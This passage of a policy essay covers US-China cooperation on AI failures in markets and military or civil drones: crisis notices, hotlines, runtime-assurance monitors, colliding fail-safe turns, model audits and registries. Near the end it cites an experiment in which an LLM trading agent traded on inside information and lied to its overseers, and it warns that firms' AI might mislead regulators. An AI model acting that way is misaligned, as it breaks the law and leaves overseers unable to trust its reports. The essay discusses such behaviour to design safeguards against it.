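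Most of this information should be public. An official who privately told Beijing that a headline was fake would give some people a valuable tip before everyone else. In 2010, market makers stayed away partly because they feared a disaster they hadn't heard about, and a public statement would have reached all of them at once. The private channel is better suited to information that regulators can't publish yet, such as the names of the firms involved or a suspected fault in a supplier's model.

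A warning could also make the other government less likely to suspect sabotage. When Chinese shares crashed in July 2015, police joined the securities regulator in investigating "malicious" short selling (betting that prices will fall). If American trading programs started a similar fall during a trade dispute, some officials in Beijing would probably suspect it was deliberate. Records showing that the same programs had also sold shares in American companies would be better evidence against sabotage than a diplomat's assurance.

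The people who have those records work for the exchanges and market regulators in each country (the SEC and the CFTC in the United States, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission in China), and they are not leading the dialogue. Bessent is reasonably well placed to bring in the Americans, because as Treasury Secretary he chairs a council of financial regulators that includes the heads of the SEC and the CFTC. The contact lists of the US-China Financial Working Group would be a sensible starting point, if they are still accurate.

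### A drone that strays or collides

The Treasury is a much worse place to report a missing drone. The notice would have to go from a Treasury official to the Pentagon, then through whichever ministry answers in Beijing to the Chinese commander whose aircraft was involved. Each person in the chain could delay or garble it. Huxiu wrote in September that China had not made clear who would take over its side of the channel. Godek and Elmgren sensibly recommend adapting existing defence channels for military AI, including the telephone link between the two defence ministries.

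In the imagined encounter over the South China Sea, an American drone lost its satellite link and turned across the path of a Chinese one. A useful notice would give the time of last contact, the route the drone was programmed to follow, whether it carried weapons and what American forces would do next. This information could help officials who meet hours later to choose between a protest and a military response, but it could not help a ship's captain who has a minute to decide whether to fire.

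The channel could also make it safer to recover the wreckage. Both navies might send ships to look for it, and the United States would not want China to examine the drone's sensors. Using the channel to agree on search areas would reduce the risk of a second accident.

If a civil drone strays, air traffic controllers need to know first. Controllers for neighbouring areas can already speak to each other directly, and any AI notice should follow their call instead of replacing it. The aviation authorities would be more useful over the next few days, particularly if other drones used the same software.

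### Whether the other side would believe it

A government that has attacked on purpose can also claim that its drone malfunctioned. A report of a malfunction is therefore weaker evidence of an accident the more often attackers would lie.

Take again the crisis in which 50 of every 60 drones that turn sharply towards a ship are attacking and the other 10 have a fault, so that any one turn has an 83% chance of being an attack. Now suppose a government whose drone has a fault reports it nine times out of ten. If attackers falsely report a fault 5% of the time, there will be 9 honest reports and 2.5 false ones, so a reported fault has a 2.5/11.5, or 22%, chance of being an attack. The table shows how this changes when attackers lie more often:

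| Attackers who falsely report a fault | Chance of an attack after a report | Chance of an attack after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 22% | 98% |
| 30% | 63% | 97% |
| 90% | 83% | 83% |

A government's report that an incident was caused by a fault is very reassuring if attackers rarely make the same claim, but useless if they make it as often as honest governments do. When such reports are reliable, silence becomes more alarming than it was before the reporting channel existed, so a government that delays its report for legal review could make an innocent fault look like an attack.

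Evidence that is hard to fake would make lying less attractive. A government could send the drone's last recorded positions, which the other side could compare with its own radar. It could also order other drones in the area to turn back. But a detailed account of why a drone lost its link would show a rival how to cause the same failure, and a company may not want its competitors to learn about a flaw in its model. Reporting only what the system did, not why, would avoid some of these problems.

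A government could also use accurate reports strategically, by reporting only incidents that embarrass the other country's companies or by using a notice to build a case for sanctions. The talks have continued despite one dispute of this kind. According to Huxiu, on 8 September three American government bodies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, and China still took part in the New York meeting. The American trade representative also kept chip export controls off the agenda. Keeping the incident channel separate from such disputes gives officials fewer reasons to stop using it.

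### Whether anyone would answer

China has often declined to take American calls in a crisis. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for a week, although the two countries had set up a presidential hotline the year before. After the Hainan collision in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior officials. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China turned down a call between the defence chiefs and said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

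These refusals had different causes. An official may be waiting for instructions, or a government may refuse in order to show anger. Better equipment and a staffed duty desk can help with the first problem but not the second. China also had a grievance in all three cases, so they may provide little evidence of how Beijing would treat a call admitting an American fault.

Calls have sometimes got through. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. He told Li that none was planned. The two had spoken before, which probably made the assurance easier to believe.

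*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes that habit the priority. Written notices would help, because an official can receive one without agreeing to a conversation or deciding on the spot what to say. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour with passages of ordinary text. A daily test between Washington and Beijing would cost little, and if a test went unanswered when there was no crisis, both governments would have time to find out why.

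## Fail-safe designs that would have to work across both countries

Even a well-prepared warning between governments takes about half an hour, so a system that fails within seconds has to reach a safe state on its own. Engineers know how to design a single aircraft to do this, but they know much less about what happens when many systems from two countries do it at once.

### What each system can safely do

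A trading program can cancel its orders and stop, but an aircraft's options depend on how it flies. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that an aircraft that takes off vertically can come to rest somewhere safe, while a fixed-wing aircraft needs a circle it can keep flying.

| System | Typical triggers | What the fail-safe does | How fast | Harm it can cause |
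| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market program | Position or loss limit, too many orders, a person using the kill switch | Cancels orders and stops | Milliseconds if automatic, minutes if a person has to act | Fewer buyers for everyone else, unwanted holdings for the firm |
| Civil drone | Lost link, low battery, closed airspace ahead | Hovers, lands or flies home | Starts within seconds | Lands on someone or crosses another drone's path |
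| Military drone | Lost link, jamming, another aircraft too close | Turns away, circles or follows a preset route home | Starts within seconds, may take hours to finish | Looks like an attack, or ends in a rival's hands |

A system can be within its limits but unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't be stopped in time. They count a state as safe only if the controls can keep the system within its limits from then on. By that standard, Everbright's program was not in a safe state when staff cut the power in 2013, because the firm still owned billions of yuan of shares that it had not meant to buy.

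Stopping can also make things worse for other traders, so the best fail-safe for one firm may be a poor one for the market. In a market with 100 equally large market makers and a feedback gain of 0.3, a 1% shock ends as a fall of about 1.4%. If 60 of them stop at the same trigger, each sale moves the price two and a half times as far, the gain rises to 0.75, and the same shock ends as a 4% fall. If those 60 firms had halved their orders instead of withdrawing, the fall would have been 1.75%.

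### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody can fully check. A simple, tested monitor watches the controller and takes over when the controller nears a safety limit. For example, a delivery drone flying towards a fence at 10 metres per second can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so the monitor must take over at least that far from the fence.

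1. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes a command. Here it wants to hold its speed for another tenth of a second.
2. The independent monitor works out where that command would take the drone. It is 25.5 metres from the fence now and would be 24.5 metres away afterwards.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple backup, which only brakes, could still stop the drone from there. It could not.
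4. The switching rule rejects the command and gives control to the backup. The drone brakes at once and stops half a metre short of the fence.
5. The complex controller gets control back when a release condition is met. This could be as soon as its commands are safe again, or only after a person has looked at the problem.

Because the monitor doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, the design is unusually suitable for two countries that don't trust each other. A Chinese company could retrain its flight software every month without proving the monitor safe again or showing the software to an American regulator.

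The Boeing 777 similarly runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747, according to *Certified Control* (2021). The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understood.

Engineers normally prove that a backup controller is safe before anyone uses it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. If a new backup plan fails its check, the system can fall back on the last plan that passed. In their case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented any collisions. Such checks depend on predicting where the other aircraft will go, which is harder when a rival country built one of them.

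### Tests in the air and in markets

Runtime assurance has already saved a pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The jet's ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Preventing collisions was only the third priority in that system's design, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Designers therefore wanted it to act only when about a second and a half or less remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have reacted. American and Chinese operators would have the same reason to switch off a monitor they both had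 to use, and they would also suspect that the other country had designed it to interfere.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a gentler version on a modified F-16 in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). It gradually mixes the pilot's commands with the backup's as the aircraft nears a limit, instead of switching suddenly. A pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force. The system passed all 14 tests, though the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down.

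These results are strong for one aircraft with fixed limits, but the pilot was human, and Singletary and colleagues leave the problem of avoiding other aircraft to future work. Singletary also runs a company that sells this kind of safety technology.

Trading firms already use parts of the design, such as position limits that work independently of the trading program. There seems to be no published trial of the whole design in a live market. It would be harder to make it work there than in a drone, because a drone's braking distance depends mostly on physics, while the time a fund needs to sell its holdings depends on other traders. A fund that can normally sell in an hour may need two if half the buyers leave, and a monitor still set for one hour would act too late.

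Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of monitoring changes the chance of an irreversible disaster. Their proof assumes that a review cannot stop the irreversible action, so it applies to a supervisor who watches trades after they happen, but not to a filter that can block an order before it leaves the firm. In practice, this is a good argument for limits that can block an action before it happens, especially a missile launch.

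### When two safe backups collide

Two aircraft can collide even if each has a sound backup. Suppose an American drone flying east and a Chinese drone flying west are heading straight at each other at 100 metres per second. Each has a monitor that starts a turn with a radius of 1 kilometre when the drones are 2 kilometres apart.

The American drone is flying east, with closed airspace to the south. Its backup steers away from closed airspace, so it turns the drone left, to the north. The Chinese drone is flying west, and its backup always turns right, which is also north. Each designer tested their backup against an aircraft that flies straight.

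| What the drones do | Closest distance |
| --- | --- |
| Neither turns | Collision |
| Only one turns | About 480 metres |
| Both turn right, or both turn left | About 830 metres |
| The American drone turns left and the Chinese drone turns right | Collision |

In the last case, each drone flies a quarter of a circle and they meet 1 kilometre north of their original line. Without the backups they would have collided after 10 seconds, and with them they collide after about 16. Either design would have passed a test on its own. (The distances assume that both drones bank instantly.)

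The F-16 system's backup turns whichever way is shorter, so another aircraft could not safely assume that the F-16 would turn right.

*Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) describes agreed right-of-way rules, such as turning right, that make two aircraft's turns match without a data link. The rules can't guarantee matching turns when other aircraft are nearby. *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (2024) looks for a method that is provably safe for two aeroplanes with no messages and no central controller. It assumes that they fly at the same speed and can see each other's position and heading accurately. The two aeroplanes also have to cooperate, so this method still needs some agreement beforehand.

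A rule to turn right would send the American drone in the example into the closed airspace, so the convention also needs a rule for which danger takes priority. Designers face the same choice within a single aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent threat first, so it might cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. Most people would accept that, but it is less clear that China would accept an American military drone entering its airspace to follow a turning rule.

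Exchanging a message, as TCAS does, is more flexible because the two aircraft can choose whichever pair of manoeuvres suits the situation. Katz and colleagues explain that when several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X calculates the worst result each possible manoeuvre could have with any of them, then picks the manoeuvre whose worst result is least bad.

Any convention the two countries agree on needs testing with the software that will follow it. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of four aircraft in 122,416 different traffic patterns, with and without a fixed order of priority. With the program DAIDALUS, adding the priorities cut the share of runs in which an aircraft took too long to reach its destination from 1.6% to zero, but raised the share in which aircraft came within 4,000 feet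 of each other from 1.4% to 2.4%. With ACAS sXu, the small-drone version of ACAS X, the share in which they came within 2,000 feet rose from about 4% to 20%. The researchers suspect that the added priorities contradicted ACAS sXu's own. If so, even a sensible rule agreed by American and Chinese officials could make collisions more likely if it conflicts with priorities already in the software.

### Auditing how alike the models are

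When hundreds of trading agents make the same mistake, a rule like the one that tells aircraft which way to turn can't help. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for auditing whole populations of models, because testing one model can't show how much its errors overlap with those of others.

Such an audit would repeat Ross and colleagues' test with the models that traders use, measuring how closely the models' trades match after excluding the part that corrects a wrong price. The evidence that this can work comes from the original test, which covered only American models in invented scenarios. No regulator appears to have tried such an audit on the agents that firms use.

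Securities regulators in both countries could commission these audits, and universities could start without the regulators. American auditors could run many Chinese models on their own computers, because the developers publish the weights. Chinese auditors would find it harder to test the leading American models, because those models are closed and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. But the two sides could publish a common set of scenarios and exchange only the models' answers. For 64 scenarios, they would exchange 64 trades per model, which would reveal very little about how the model works.

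A bigger weakness is that an audit of the bare model could miss the instructions, data and limits that firms add to it. Auditing the finished agent would include these but expose trade secrets. The scenarios should also include shocking headlines, since the earlier experiments suggest that models agree most when the news is dramatic.

### Diversity rules and identifiers

Regulators could also limit how much trading depends on any one model. Nagaraj and Lee favour reducing this shared dependence before anything goes wrong, though their numbers are only illustrative.

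Requiring different suppliers would reduce risk less than it seems. Ross and colleagues divide the variance of an agent's unexplained trades among its model family, the environment all agents share, and the individual agent. Suppose the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.7, and two from different families have 0.4. In a large market split evenly between two families, the average is 0.55. Adding more families brings the average closer to 0.4 but never below it, because all the agents still read the same news.

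The real benefit could be smaller still, since the studies disagree on whether models from the same developer share more errors.

Engineers of safety-critical machines have a better approach to diversity: they use different algorithms or sensors for the same task. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that this reduces shared failures, while ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults. A trading firm could apply the same approach by checking an LLM agent's orders with a simple statistical program that doesn't read the news, so that a false headline couldn't mislead both.

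Each country could adopt a diversity rule on its own, and firms would only have to tell their own regulator which models they use. Many firms would resist, since each wants the most capable model even if a mixture would make the market safer. Neither government is likely to order its banks to rely on the other country's models, so each country would have to achieve diversity with its own.

To enforce such a rule, a regulator must know which model generated an order. Danielsson and Uthemann propose an AI registry in which financial firms record every AI system they use in critical functions. A regulator could extend this by attaching an identifier to each agent's orders, naming the responsible firm and the model version. If 400 accounts suddenly sold, officials could see within minutes whether they shared a model. The evidence for this design is also indirect. Account records helped researchers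 explain the 2010 flash crash, and aircraft addresses let collision-avoidance systems settle ties, but neither case tested identifiers for AI agents.

Only regulators should have access to the identifiers. If they were public, an attacker could see which accounts a particular fake headline was likely to fool. China's regulators already collect the names of trading software, so collecting the name of the underlying model too would be a modest change. The two countries would only need a common format so that, after a crash, one could tell the other that a particular model version had caused the selling. A dishonest firm could still report the wrong model, so regulators would have to inspect some firms.

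### Stress tests and links between AI systems

A joint stress test would ask firms in both countries what they would do in a hypothetical crisis. The Bank of England has run a version for its own market. It presented firms with a shock, combined their planned reactions and asked them to respond again. The second round is useful because one firm's sensible sale can change what the others should do.

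Such a test could provide the first rough estimate of the cross gain between the United States and China. If firms in China said they would sell 20 billion yuan of mainland shares after a 5% fall in American shares, and selling 10 billion yuan lowers the mainland market by 1%, the Chinese market would fall 2%. The cross gain from America to China would then be 0.4. Each country's regulators could run the test separately and exchange only the totals.

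Those totals are still sensitive, because a hostile government could use them to estimate how much pressure would start a crash. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that states could use AI to attack a rival's financial system while denying responsibility. A government might therefore report more resilience than it has, and the other side could hardly check.

Danielsson and Uthemann would replace the questionnaires with direct links between the authorities' AI and private firms' AI. A central bank's system could query the firms' systems on how they would react to an emergency loan programme, combine the answers, send back the result and repeat until the answers stopped changing. This could be much faster than the Bank of England's exercise and run for many more rounds. They also suggest linking the AI systems of different authorities.

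The case for these links rests on a theoretical model, and no one has tried them. The firms' systems might also mislead a central bank, for example by saying they would hold their shares and then selling them. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which an LLM, told to make profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers.

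Each country could test the idea at home, where the regulator can compare a firm's answers with its later trades. A live link between Washington and Beijing is far less realistic, because the questions would reveal planned interventions and the answers would reveal what the firms were likely to do.

### Objections to a common fail-safe

A single stop button for both countries would be a bad idea. If it failed, it would fail in both, and anyone who broke into it could close both countries' markets or ground their drones. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues make the same objection to a central traffic system for drones, and Nagaraj and Lee show how widespread dependence on one model makes that model a more attractive target.

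The two countries can avoid most of this danger by agreeing on a common rule while keeping their switches separate. An American drone and a Chinese drone can both turn right to avoid a collision without connecting their governments' computers. But if manufacturers in both countries copied the same free monitoring software, one bug could still disable both fleets' backups. Writing the software independently to a public specification would be safer but would cost more.

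Limits can also encourage systems to act just before the limits apply, a magnet effect that may have occurred in China in 2016. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to anticipate trading halts and avoid them by moving to other markets. A partial remedy could borrow from the gradual control in the F-16 tests. A broker could reduce a program's maximum order size step by step as losses grow, so that there is no single cutoff to act before. The program could still learn the schedule and sell early, and nobody seems to have tested whether a gradual limit causes less rushing than a sudden one.

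Most of the useful measures don't require either government to let the other control its weapons or its markets, which surely neither would accept. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and sharing the designs gave the United States no control over Soviet weapons.

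### How much cooperation each measure needs

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of AI safety work by the risks of sharing them with a rival. Sharing might advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judge common protocols and verification methods easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them carries less risk. The comparison does not estimate how much each area would improve safety.

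Applied to markets and aircraft, it suggests the following order:

| Cooperation needed | Measures | What each country reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Order limits and kill switches, runtime assurance, a national AI registry, limits on dependence on one model | Nothing |
| Matching public standards | A turning rule or coordination message, a lost-link signal, a format for agent identifiers, common audit scenarios | The rules, and the models' answers if it publishes them |
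| An agreement that each side can check | Minimum distances between military drones, exchanges of stress-test results, links between authorities' AI | From drone positions that radar can already see to plans for a financial crisis |

Both countries should start with the measures they can take alone. A working position limit would have stopped Knight's program almost at once, whatever China did. These measures also help abroad, since a fault that stays inside one firm can't spread to another country. But they don't prevent failures like the one in the two-drone example, where each country does careful work and the drones still collide.

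Public standards can fix that while revealing few secrets, and rival countries have already adopted such standards in aviation. ASTM F3269, an American industry standard for runtime assurance in drones, could be a starting point for a common one. The main danger is that companies or governments will push for rules that favour their own products, as Bucknall and colleagues say has happened in other fields.

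Some of the measures that need a checkable agreement are much easier to check than others. Radar can show whether a military drone kept its distance, but not when its software would open fire. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the flights would reveal. They also warn that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool, and suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. In markets, anyone can see whether an exchange has halted trading, so a promise to announce halts in a standard form would be easy to check. A limit on how many trading agents use the same model would be harder to check, because the records that could prove compliance stay with each country's own firms and regulators.
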